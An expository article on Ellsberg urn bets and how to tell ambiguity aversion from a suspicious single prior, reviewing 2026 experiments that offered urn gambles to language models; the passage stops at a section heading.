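# Telling ambiguity aversion apart from a suspicious single prior in AI choice experiments

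## Urn bets, single priors and sets of priors

An Ellsberg bet is a choice between two gambles with the same prize, where the chooser knows the odds of only one. The usual version has two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn could hold any mix of red and black balls, and the chooser learns nothing about which mix it is. The chooser picks an urn, someone draws a ball from it, and a red ball wins $100.

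The bet is named after Daniel Ellsberg, who reported in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that most people he asked preferred to draw from the known urn both when red wins and when black wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a strict preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones. The term refers only to the choices, not to their cause.

Researchers have since put the same question to language models, and several choose the known urn, as people do. A model that does so may hold a set of probabilities for red and judge each bet by the worst of them. It may instead hold a single probability and suspect that someone has rigged the urn. Or it may have neither belief and repeat an answer that is common in its training text. These explanations predict different choices. A model that guards against the worst probability in a set should avoid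 unknown odds even where nobody could have tampered with them, while a suspicious model should stop avoiding them once tampering is impossible. Before an experiment can tell the explanations apart, we need to know which beliefs a choice between urns can rule out, and the mathematics for that is short.

### One probability or many

The idea that choices reveal probabilities is older than Ellsberg's bet. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a test in which someone can bet on either of two events for the same prize. The event they choose is the one they think more likely. If their bets are consistent enough, an observer can infer numerical probabilities from them, even for events that have no statistics.

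*Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (Eichberger and Pirner, 2018) describes Savage's theory of subjective expected utility in terms of possible states of the world, outcomes, and actions. Each action yields one outcome in each state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among actions obey certain axioms, the agent behaves as though it had a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a single probability distribution over the states. It always chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities.

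The utility function hardly matters in the urn bet. There are only two outcomes, winning and not winning, so maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing the chance of the better outcome, as Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) point out in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*. Ordinary risk aversion therefore cannot explain a preference for the known urn, which leaves the probability of red as the remaining factor.

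A sharp prior is a single distribution that represents all of an agent's uncertainty. An agent with a sharp prior may still be very unsure what the urn holds. It might think every mix from 0 to 100 red balls is equally likely, or it might think the urn is either all red or all black, with even odds on each. In both cases, the probability of drawing red on a single draw is one half, which the agent finds by multiplying the share of red balls in each possible mix by the probability of that mix and adding up the results. Ellsberg recognized that a subject facing his urn could reason this way, asking how likely it was that the experimenter had rigged it, and in which direction, and combining the answers into one estimate.

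The alternative is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent an agent's uncertainty, with no weights for averaging them into one. An agent with a credal set also needs a rule for choosing, and the best known is the maxmin rule. The agent values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, then takes the bet with the highest value. Suppose the set contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7 for the unknown urn. A bet on red from that urn is then worth a 0.3 chance of the prize. So is a bet on black, because the probability of black falls to 0.3 when the probability of red is 0.7. The known urn offers a 0.5 chance on either color, so the agent prefers it whichever color it bets on.

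*How much ambiguity aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) distinguishes two forms of the maxmin rule by how wide the set is. In the objective form, the set contains every distribution that the stated facts allow, while in the subjective form, due to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent may leave some out for reasons of its own. Under the objective form, a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth nothing, because the urn might hold no red balls, so the agent should prefer a known urn with a single red ball. Many of Ellsberg's subjects kept to the known urn when its odds fell to 49 in 100, but he expected them to switch at some point as the odds got worse, which fits a narrower set better. When the set contains only one distribution, the maxmin rule becomes ordinary expected utility, so the sharp prior is a special case of the credal set.

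### The color swap

Suppose an agent faces the bet once, with red as the winning color, and takes the known urn. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Any *p* below one half explains the choice, so the choice is no evidence against a single prior. The agent could arrive at such a *p* in many ways, such as by thinking that red is scarce. A single prior on which one particular color is scarce, whichever color the agent bets on, is called fixed pessimism below.

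For an agent with no reason to favor either color, the natural belief is that *p* is exactly one half. Both urns then offer the same chance of winning, so the agent is indifferent and the theory permits either choice. Oechssler and Roomets (2014) remark in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* that even an agent with a single prior could be forgiven for using the known number of balls as a tie-breaker. Such an agent might choose the known urn every time without being averse to ambiguity.

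Now repeat the choice with black as the winning color. This is the color swap, and it is what gives the experiment its force. If the agent strictly prefers the known urn both times, then:

- for red, 0.5 > *p*;
- for black, 0.5 > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.5.

No single probability for red satisfies both conditions. A fixed belief that red is scarce can't explain the pattern, because it implies that black is plentiful, so the agent should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black. For the same reason, a single prior can't produce the opposite pattern, a strict preference for the unknown urn on both colors, which Ellsberg found in a small minority. The agent with the credal set from 0.3 to 0.7 prefers the known urn for both colors, because it compares 0.3 with 0.5 each time.

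The argument requires *p* to stay the same across both choices. An agent that expects the unknown urn to be stacked against whichever color it bets on has no fixed *p*, so it can hold a single, suspicious prior and still choose the known urn both times. The preference for the known urn must also be strict, because an agent with *p* at one half that breaks ties toward the known urn makes the same two choices without contradiction.

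The usual remedy for ties is to make the known urn slightly worse. Kuzmics and colleagues gave their known urn 49 winning balls out of 100 and offered three bets side by side: the known urn, one color from the unknown urn, or the other color from the unknown urn. Whatever *p* is, either *p* or 1 − *p* is at least 0.5, so one of the bets on the unknown urn always has a better chance of winning than the known urn. Choosing the known urn even once therefore contradicts any single value of *p*, and tie-breaking can't explain the choice.

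Asking the same chooser both questions can hide ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask several questions and then pay for one picked at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes how a calculating subject can exploit this by betting on the unknown urn both times, once on each color. If the first bet wins with probability *p*, the second wins with probability 1 − *p*, so when a fair coin decides which answer counts, the overall chance of winning is one half whatever the urn holds. Someone with a credal set who treats the two questions as a package can therefore accept the unknown urn without the risk that the maxmin rule guards against, and will look like an agent with a single prior. Ellsberg saw a version of this problem, noting that his subjects never got to choose urn and color freely together, because they could then have tossed a coin to pick a color in the unknown urn. Avoiding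 the unknown urn on both colors is therefore informative, but a subject who doesn't avoid it may only have hedged.

### The three-color urn

Ellsberg's other problem produces the contradiction with a single urn. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The chooser first picks between bets I and II, then between III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
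|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer I to II and IV to III. With a single prior, preferring I to II means red is more likely than black. Preferring IV to III means black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. The two preferences contradict each other, just as in the color swap. An agent that follows the maxmin rule and considers every possible mix compares worst-case chances of winning, so it picks I (1/3 against 0) and IV (2/3 against 1/3), as most people do.

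This version also shows that choosing I and IV violates Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that an agent should ignore any state in which its options pay the same. If the ball is yellow, bets I and II both pay nothing, and bets III and IV both pay $100. Without the yellow column, III is identical to I and IV to II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. People who choose I and IV let the yellow balls affect their choice, because adding yellow to black turns a bet with unknown odds into one with known odds.

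Ellsberg described these people with a rule milder than maxmin, and he did not think they expected the worst. Under his rule, an agent has a best estimate of the probabilities and a set of distributions that it cannot confidently dismiss. It values each bet by a weighted average of the expected utility under the best estimate and the lowest expected utility over the set. The weight on the best estimate reflects how far the agent trusts it. In his example, a win is worth 6 units of utility, the best estimate gives each color one third, and the weight on that estimate is one quarter. Bets I to IV then score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which yields the usual pattern. If a few sample draws raise the weight to three quarters, the scores of II and III rise to 1.5 and 3.5 and the preferences weaken. With full confidence in the best estimate, the agent has a single prior and the preferences disappear.

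### How common the pattern is in people

Ellsberg put his questions to colleagues and others and reported their answers, but he did not run an experiment in the modern sense. Some well-known economists, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, followed Savage's axioms or said they would. Others violated the axioms, thought it over, and stood by their choices. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was in this group when last asked.

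Later laboratory work has confirmed the pattern, though less firmly than its fame suggests. In their 2015 article, Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 39 experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects counted as ambiguity averse. In their working paper, which lists 40 studies, the average share is 56.6% and the median 58.5%, but individual studies range from 8% to 93%. The average drops to 51.2% among studies that checked for a strict preference, about what one would expect if some subjects in the other studies were indifferent and merely breaking ties.

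The two economists then ran their own experiment. Each participant made only one decision, so no one could hedge. The known color made up 9 of the 30 marbles, so anyone who thought the two unknown colors were equally common had a reason to bet on one of those instead. About 40% still chose the known color. As explained above, a single decision cannot by itself rule out fixed pessimism, so they also asked participants what mix they expected and why they had chosen as they did. Few reported lopsided beliefs. Most of those who chose the known color despite its worse odds said that it was safer.

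Ambiguity aversion also depends on the stakes and the odds. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) found the usual aversion for moderately likely gains, but for losses and less likely gains their subjects were neutral or even preferred the unknown odds. Binmore and colleagues varied the number of red balls in the three-color problem to find the point at which each subject became indifferent. To their surprise, assuming that subjects thought black and white (their third color) were equally likely predicted the choices better than any theory of ambiguity aversion.

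The most recent evidence also shows that people differ. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyzed 154 subjects who each chose many times how to split money among three securities, one with a known one-third chance of paying and two with unknown chances. A model that weights the worst and best cases in a set of priors better described 42.9% of subjects, while a single prior with equal chances for all three securities better described 44.8%. The average subject showed only mild ambiguity aversion. So a single prior with equal chances describes many people, even though human behavior motivated the theory of credal sets.

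### What an AI choice experiment consists of

To run this kind of experiment on an AI system, the researcher writes a prompt that describes the urns, the winning color and the prize, and asks the model to pick an urn. Some studies might instead build an environment, a simulated task in which the model acts over several steps, for example by drawing sample balls or spending a budget before it chooses. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The researcher therefore runs the prompt many times and records how often the model picks the known urn.

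The share of runs in which a model takes the known urn is easy to confuse with the percentages from human studies. A human study might find that 57% of people are ambiguity averse. If a model takes the known urn in 57% of runs, the figure describes one system whose answers vary, and it could come from a weak preference, indifference, or something close to a coin toss. In a paired test, a model that picks urns at random will take the known urn on both colors in a quarter of all pairs, which can look like ambiguity aversion. A rate near 100% on both colors rules out random picking, but if the known urn has even odds, the model could still have a single prior of one half and consistently break ties in favor of the known urn.

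Models are easier to test than people in one respect. A researcher can ask the red question and the black question in separate runs, so the model answers each with no memory of the other and cannot hedge across the two. The researcher can also change any other detail of the set-up, such as the order of the urns, from run to run while keeping the model fixed.

Payoffs are the weaker point. Usually the model picks a gamble in a story, with no real urn or money. Five of the 40 human studies in Oechssler and Roomets's list also paid nothing for the choices, and Ellsberg, half in jest, praised purely hypothetical experiments because real play would have revealed color preferences and many other biases. A hypothetical prize is enough to show the contradiction, as long as the model's answers treat winning as better than losing. But a model loses nothing by answering a made-up bet carelessly, so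 the experimenter has to establish that it is trying to win, for example by offering it an urn with plainly better odds.

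## What language models have chosen in urn experiments

Three research projects published in 2026 offered urn bets to language models. The models bet only on red in the first project, and on red and then on black in the second. The third used a wider range of urn gambles, but its author analyzed the choices with a formula that assumes a single prior. Most models in the first project, and all four main models in the second, chose the known urn nearly every time. What these choices show about the models' beliefs depends on the details of the prompts.

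### Betting on red only

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, examined whether language models decide as people do, and whether induced emotions shift their decisions. The urn bet was one of many tasks. They used mostly small, open-weight models: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and two versions of Olmo3-7B, "Think" and "Instruct". Of the two, only "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers.

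In a sample prompt, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. A red ball from either urn won $30, and the model had to reply with the text of one option. The researchers varied the size of the prize, the wording and the order of the two urns. In their description of the task, they do not say how many trials each model answered.

Most of the models took the known urn on nearly every trial, which Tak and colleagues call "near-ceiling ambiguity aversion, far stronger than typical human levels". The comparison with people needs care because the researchers used greedy decoding, in which a model always produces its most likely next word and so gives the same answer to the same prompt. Their percentage is the share of prompt versions in which a model chose the known urn, and it doesn't measure how strong the preference is. A model that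 favored the known urn by 51 to 49 in every version of the prompt would still choose it every time.

The larger problem is that red was the winning color in both urns on every trial. Any single prior that puts the chance of red in the unknown urn below one half explains the result, whether the model thinks red is scarce or thinks someone filled the urn to make the bet lose. Tak and colleagues mention that pessimistic beliefs about unknown odds may add to people's avoidance of ambiguous investments. Their task cannot separate such beliefs from an aversion to ambiguity.

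The experiment rules out random choice for most of these models and, because the order of the urns varied, also rules out that they simply took whichever came first. Olmo3-7B Instruct seemed neutral between the urns at first, but closer analysis showed that its choices mostly followed the order of the options. Without that check, its near-even split between the urns could easily have been mistaken for a single prior of one half.

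The same caution applies to the emotion results. In one study, sadness made people less averse to ambiguity. Tak and colleagues tried to reproduce this by adding a "sadness" vector to the models' internal activations. Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B Think then chose the known urn less often. Telling Qwen3-4B in the prompt to act sad had a small effect in the opposite direction, and Qwen3-8B behaved erratically. The researchers interpret the drop as a move toward ambiguity neutrality, but a model that answers more randomly also chooses the known urn closer to half the time. Emotional steering modestly lowered the models' scores on basic consistency tests, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Stronger steering lowered the scores more, so some of the apparent neutrality could be noise.

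The other tasks suggest that Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched on, was trying to win. When it chose between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds, it switched sharply from one to the other where their expected values were equal. Its choices also implied that it weighted probabilities close to their stated values. Careless answering is therefore a poor explanation of its urn choices. Models that answered without reasoning often responded only weakly to expected value, so their urn choices are weaker evidence of any belief.

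Even a reasoning model can give an answer that doesn't match its reasoning. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that an AI has no preferences and that the user might be testing it. It settled on "Indifferent" but then answered $30. That question allowed "Indifferent" as a reply, but the sample urn prompt did not, so a model that was indifferent between the urns still had to name one.

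### Betting on red and then on black

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) include the missing color in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They asked twelve models sixteen classic questions from psychology and economics. The four main models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The current draft is from January 2026, but they collected the responses in 2024.

The urn question closely follows Ellsberg's. Urn C holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn U holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. In Scenario A, the model picks an urn and wins $20 if the ball is red. In Scenario B, it picks again and wins $20 if the ball is black. The model answers both in a single reply. For each scenario, it gives a choice, a confidence level and a short explanation, and labels its reasoning as intuitive or analytical.

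The researchers sent this prompt to each model 100 times, with the temperature, which controls how random the text is, set to 0.5. They classified each reply as "rational", "human-like" (irrational, but matching what most people do) or neither. All 400 replies from the four main models were human-like, meaning that the model chose the known urn for both colors.

Random picking can't explain a result of 100 out of 100. We can be 95% confident that each model gives this answer to this prompt at least 97% of the time. Bini and colleagues treat each reply as a separate participant, but all 100 replies are to the same wording, so a reworded prompt might get a different result.

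The result is strong evidence against fixed pessimism. A model that thought red was scarce should have switched to the unknown urn when black became the winning color, and none did. But each model gives both answers in the same reply, so it has already written and explained its choice for red when it chooses for black. It could choose the known urn for red out of pessimism and then choose it again for black to be consistent. The prompt includes an instruction to "treat each scenario as completely separate from the other", but the model may not follow it. Asking about the two colors in separate runs would rule out this explanation.

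That instruction also makes bet-dependent suspicion easier to sustain. If both bets use the same unchanged urn, it can't be short of both red and black. But a model that treats the scenarios as separate may respond as if each bet had its own urn, and someone hostile could then have left red balls out of the urn for the red bet and black balls out of the urn for the black bet. The prompt includes nothing about who filled the urns or whether that person knew the winning color, so a suspicious single prior can produce all 400 replies.

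A model with no preference between the urns could also have chosen the known urn both times, simply by breaking ties that way. The known urn offered exactly even odds, so a model with a single prior of one half would have been indifferent, and the prompt had no option for indifference. Bini and colleagues would still class that reply as human-like and irrational.

This is more of a worry because the known urn came first in both scenarios, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% on this question. The four models' other answers rule that out as a general habit. In a pair of questions about gains and losses, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the second option and then the first in every reply, while Llama 3 70B chose the second option both times. A model could still fall back on the first option when it sees no difference between the options.

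### Urn gambles with point probabilities

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) wanted to measure how closely a model's choices follow expected utility when nobody has a list of correct answers. He gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices among 30 urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3.

The gambles vary in how much they reveal:

- Eight give every ball count. In one, an urn of 100 balls has 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white, paying $3, $1, $2 and nothing.
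- Twelve give limits. One urn of 90 balls has 30 red, and the other 60 include at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow.
- Ten give the count of only one color, as in Ellsberg's three-color urn.

Helzner used 100 problems, each offering two to four gambles. Showing each problem in three different orders and repeating the whole set at five temperatures produced 1,500 choices per model.

Before choosing, the language model wrote a short assessment of each gamble. Helzner turned these assessments into lists of numbers and used them to estimate a probability for each payout of each gamble. Multiplying those probabilities by the utilities of the payouts and adding up the results gives the gamble an expected utility *V*. The chance that the language model picks gamble *i* from a menu is then

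P(*i*) = exp(α*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α*V*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the gambles on the menu. The number α measures sensitivity to expected utility. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the language model almost always picks the gamble with the highest *V*.

For GPT-4o, the estimate of α fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to about 52 at temperature 1.5, and the probability of an overall downward trend was 0.98. For Claude, the estimates moved up and down without a clear trend, and the same probability was 0.77. However, Claude's temperature setting stops at 1.0, and when only temperatures up to 1.0 are included, the probability for GPT-4o is also 0.77, according to Helzner's separate report on that model, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026). The difference between the two models on the urn task therefore comes largely from GPT-4o's behavior at 1.5.

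The temperature setting can change how consistently at least one model, GPT-4o, chooses among urns. Known-urn percentages may therefore not be directly comparable when one team used greedy decoding and another used a temperature of 0.5.

None of this shows whether either model avoids unknown odds. In an accompanying article, *From Insurance to Urns*, Helzner (2026) writes that the study "does not test ambiguity aversion". It doesn't because the formula gives every payout a point probability even when the gamble leaves the odds open.

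The maxmin chooser whose credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.7 values a bet on either color at a 0.3 chance of winning. Helzner's formula can reproduce both values with point probabilities of 0.3. A real sharp prior could not, because the chances of red and black must add up to 1. But the formula estimates payout probabilities for each gamble, and no rule links the estimates across gambles. Helzner notes that with 32 numbers describing each of only 30 gambles, the formula can fit any pattern of beliefs across them, constrained only by a statistical prior. The contradiction that the color swap relies on therefore can't arise.

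Some avoidance of unknown odds may not fit even these flexible beliefs. The formula then treats it as noise, which lowers α. Helzner concludes that this kind of model cannot separate an attitude to ambiguity from distorted beliefs or randomness. Even a good fit does not rule out ambiguity aversion, since a chooser who strongly dislikes ambiguity could fit the formula well, with a high α and pessimistic probabilities.

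He names two remedies, a formula with an explicit weight on the worst case and a separate analysis of each of the three groups of gambles he had pooled. The report on GPT-4o lists data files for refitting the formula, so the separate analysis could start from choices he has already collected. That analysis would show whether GPT-4o avoids the vaguest gambles but not why, because a model with a single prior that favors a rigged urn would also value those gambles less.

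### Newer models

All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other three main models in Bini and colleagues' study in 2024. A search in December 2026 found no published urn test of that year's frontier models.

The nearest experiments use gambles with stated odds. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In one example, there are two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job (worth $240 on average) and one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job (worth $280). The models tended to recommend calling the safer lead first, but in separate sessions they put a higher price on the riskier one. If this also happens with urns, a model could choose the known urn and still price the unknown one higher,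 so a single choice may not reveal a stable ranking.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 frontier and open models with human subjects. It presented the gambles either as explicit descriptions or as histories of past outcomes. This study, too, examined risky choice rather than bets on an urn of unknown mix.

The older results give conflicting hints about what newer models would do. Across six questions about preferences, including the urn bet, Bini and colleagues found that the newer large models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors. They suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, which would fit the idea that the urn choice is a learned answer. Instructing the models to act as rational investors who maximize expected utility lowered the share of human-like answers by only about 4 points. Tak and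 colleagues, however, found that reasoning before answering pushed models toward maximizing expected value. If a model does this and treats both colors as equally likely, the two urns have the same expected value, so its choice could depend on the wording or the order of the options.

### Which readings survive

In the table, a reading "survives" if it could explain the choices the researchers observed. "Indifference" means the model has a single prior of one half and picks the known urn when the two urns are tied. "Learned answer" means the model repeats a familiar response without holding either belief.

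| Study | Credal set with maxmin rule | Fixed pessimism | Bet-dependent suspicion | Indifference | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues, most models | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Tak and colleagues, Olmo3-7B Instruct | Not tested: choices mostly follow option order | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bini and colleagues, four main models | Survives | Fails, unless the answer for black copies the answer for red | Survives | Survives | Survives |
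| Helzner, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested: formula assumes point probabilities | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

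## The view that the choice reveals a set of priors

Someone who knows nothing about an urn's contents has no evidence for any particular probability of red. Those who explain Ellsberg's pattern by a credal set argue that such an agent may reasonably consider a range of probabilities and prefer a bet whose chance of winning doesn't depend on which of them is right. The agent can then sensibly avoid betting on either color from the unknown urn without suspecting whoever filled it.

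### Ellsberg's defense

Ellsberg wanted to explain why sensible people who accepted Savage's axioms elsewhere broke them here, and why they stood by their choices after thinking them over. He proposed that people judge how likely an event is and, separately, how far they trust that estimate. Someone might think red and black equally likely after watching a thousand draws from an urn or after watching none, but they would have much less reason to trust the estimate in the second case.

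Ellsberg argued that the estimate already includes any evidence for or against red, so this lack of trust can't show up in it. He treated suspicions of a rigged urn as part of the estimate too. Most of his subjects were indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, so he concluded that any such suspicions had balanced out. They were still reluctant to use that urn, which he attributed to how little they trusted their estimate.

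Ellsberg also imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities, each with its proper weight, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious subject replies that the estimate is a poor guide. He would act on it if the bet were for pennies, but with more at stake he wants an option whose expected value stays about the same across all the reasonable probabilities. In the two-urn bet, he can get this protection without giving up any expected value by his own estimate, because the known urn has even odds and he puts the chance of winning from the unknown urn at one half.

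Ellsberg called this attitude "conservatism, not pessimism". The subject acts as though the worst were somewhat more likely than he believes, but an observer sees only the actions. In Ellsberg's three-color example, the subject gives his best estimate a weight of one quarter. He then bets on black as if its chance were 1/12 and against black as if its chance were 7/12. Ellsberg acknowledged that the same formula would describe a true pessimist, whose beliefs actually changed with the bet. His case for conservatism therefore rests on both people's choices and what they said about them.

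### The maxmin rule

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the idea a mathematical foundation. They suggest that a subject facing the unknown urn has too little information to form a single prior, so she considers a set of priors, and that she follows the maxmin rule because she dislikes uncertainty.

They then worked out which preferences this rule produces. The standard theory has an independence axiom about mixtures, which are like lotteries that decide which of two bets will count. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers bet *f* to bet *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* and any third bet to the same mixture of *g* and that bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this axiom only for third bets that don't depend on the unknown state. A third bet that does depend on it might offset the uncertainty in *g* but not in *f*, which would give a cautious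 agent a good reason to reverse its preference. They added an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

These axioms, together with some routine conditions such as a complete and consistent ranking of all bets, are equivalent to the maxmin rule. Any agent that satisfies them all behaves as though it had a utility function and a credal set. If the set is required to be closed and to contain every mixture of its members, the agent's preferences determine it uniquely, unless the agent is indifferent among all bets.

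Suppose the set contains every probability of red from 0.44 to 0.56. The agent then values the bets as follows:

- red from the unknown urn: the lowest probability of red is 0.44;
- black from the unknown urn: the lowest probability of black is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44;
- either color from the known urn: 0.5.

The agent chooses the known urn whether the bet is on red or black. Its matching probability is 0.44 for each color, so it would choose a known urn with 45 winning balls in 100, but not one with 43. The two values add to 0.88 because the worst case for red and the worst case for black come from different distributions. A suspicious single prior can also produce 0.44 for both colors, so these numbers alone don't establish that the agent has a credal set.

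The theorem doesn't close this gap, because it concerns an agent's preferences over every possible bet. An experimenter who has seen a model choose the known urn twice has checked very few of those preferences. The case for a credal set becomes stronger if the model also behaves as the rule predicts on other bets.

### Narrower ranges and balanced bets

This view predicts that if the agent's set of priors matches the range of contents the experimenter states, the known urn's advantage will shrink as that range narrows.

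| Stated number of red balls in 100 | Value of a bet on either color | Advantage of the known urn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 to 70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 44 to 56 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 49 to 51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| exactly 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

An expected-utility agent with a single prior that treats the colors alike would value both bets at 0.5 in every row. But a value that rises as the range narrows doesn't rule out bet-dependent suspicion, since a narrower range also leaves a hostile filler less room to stack the urn. Ellsberg had some informal evidence for this trend. His subjects would pay somewhat more to draw from the unknown urn after a sample of two or four balls split evenly between the colors, though still much less than for the known urn.

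The set-of-priors view also predicts that an agent can prefer a mixture of two bets to either bet alone. If a fair coin decides whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn holds. An agent with the credal set above values each color at 0.44 but the coin bet at 0.5. Under a fixed single prior, a mixture of two bets can never be worth more than the better of the two.

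Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested the coin bet on people. Their known urn had 49 winning balls in 100, and each subject made one choice. Some could choose only the known urn or one of the two colors in the unknown urn. Others could also choose a coin bet, in which a third party tossed a coin after the draw. Before choosing, some subjects in each group watched two short videos about the coin. One explained that tossing the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, and the other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is again unknown.

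Without the coin bet, 45% of subjects chose the known urn, and 58% did so after both videos. With the coin bet, the share fell from 37% to 23% after the videos. As a credal set predicts, the explanations in the videos made people more willing to avoid the unknown urn when the maxmin rule allows it, and less willing when the coin bet makes the known urn a dominated choice. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as a sign that people endorse ambiguity aversion on reflection, as Ellsberg thought.

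The evidence is only suggestive. Each of these groups had fewer than 61 people, and the rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance. The gap between 58% and 23% is too large to be chance, but the researchers thought of comparing those groups only after seeing the data. The 23% who still chose the known urn were not following the maxmin rule.

Experiments can also show what kind of set an agent would need. Eliaz and Ortoleva (2011), in *A Variation on Ellsberg*, used a bag of 20 black poker chips and 40 that were red or green in an unknown mix. Most subjects would rather win $20 on black than $20 on red. The researchers added a bet on red that paid one dollar for each red chip in the bag. Both its odds and its prize were unknown, yet 40% of the subjects who had preferred black to red ranked this bet above black.

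A common textbook version of the maxmin rule predicts the wrong ranking. Suppose the worst distribution in the set puts all its probability on exactly 15 red chips. For an agent that cares only about expected dollars, the $20 bet on black is worth $6.67 and the $20 bet on red is worth $5. The new bet is worth 15/60 × $15 = $3.75, so it should come last. To rank it first, the agent needs distributions that spread their probability over different numbers of red chips. One that gives even odds to 0 and 36 red chips makes the $20 bet on red worth $6 and the new bet worth $10.80. The maxmin rule can therefore fit these choices only if each pessimistic distribution in the set gives some probability to more than 20 red chips. The result also counts against the simpler idea that people avoid a bet whenever some information about it is missing.

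### Levi's incomplete preferences

Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that the agent can rank any two bets, but the philosopher Isaac Levi dropped that assumption. Helzner's article on the urn tests explains that Levi thought people who make Ellsberg's choices violate the axiom requiring a complete ranking rather than the sure-thing principle. Levi (1986), in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, traces this to a view of inquiry on which people should suspend judgment on a disputed point until they resolve it.

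Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, separates two states of mind that a set of probabilities might represent. An agent with imprecise probabilities is committed to a single number but can't work out what it is, while an agent with indeterminate probabilities refuses to settle on one number and may be clear that it is refusing. Levi defends indeterminate probabilities as rational. He allows an agent to choose any option that is best under at least one probability in its set, and no other.

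Suppose again that the set runs from 0.44 to 0.56 and the known urn offers even odds. Betting on red from the unknown urn is best if the probability of red is 0.53, and betting on the known urn is best if that probability is 0.47. Levi's agent may choose either bet, but it isn't indifferent between them. If the known urn improved to 52 winning balls, an indifferent agent would switch to it, while Levi's agent could still choose either because 0.53 remains in its set.

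Since its beliefs don't decide the choice, the agent may turn to a second criterion. Levi's example is security, which means choosing the permitted option with the highest minimum expected utility. The agent then chooses the known urn, whose minimum is 0.5 against 0.44 for the other urn, whether the bet is on red or black. Levi writes that this is "not a counsel of pessimism", because the agent hasn't changed its beliefs to favor the bad outcome. He also doesn't think a rational agent has to use security as its second criterion.

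Levi's rule and the maxmin rule agree on these pairs but differ when the agent can choose among three bets: red from the unknown urn, black from the unknown urn, or a known urn with 49 winning balls. No single probability of red makes the known urn the best of the three, so Levi's rule forbids choosing it. The maxmin agent chooses it because 0.49 is more than 0.44. Kuzmics and colleagues offered their subjects these three options without the coin bet. The 45% who chose the known urn, and the 58% who did so after the videos, broke Levi's rule but could have been following the maxmin rule. A researcher could give a language model the same three options.

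*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the two approaches by using the same set of priors for both. The agent has a firm preference only when every prior in the set supports it, and it uses the maxmin rule when it must choose without one. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, a philosophical article on Ellsberg's problem, is more critical of Levi. It accepts sets of probabilities as a good account of belief, but argues that they only make Ellsberg's choices permissible. Something else is needed to explain why a person prefers the known urn, and a security criterion that explains this preference departs from expected utility by more than giving up a complete ranking.

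In an AI experiment, a model with a credal set and no security criterion could choose either urn, so an even split between them is not evidence against a credal set. If a model with a credal set consistently avoids the unknown urn, its choices reflect its rule for choosing as well as its beliefs.

### Agents trained to avoid the unfamiliar

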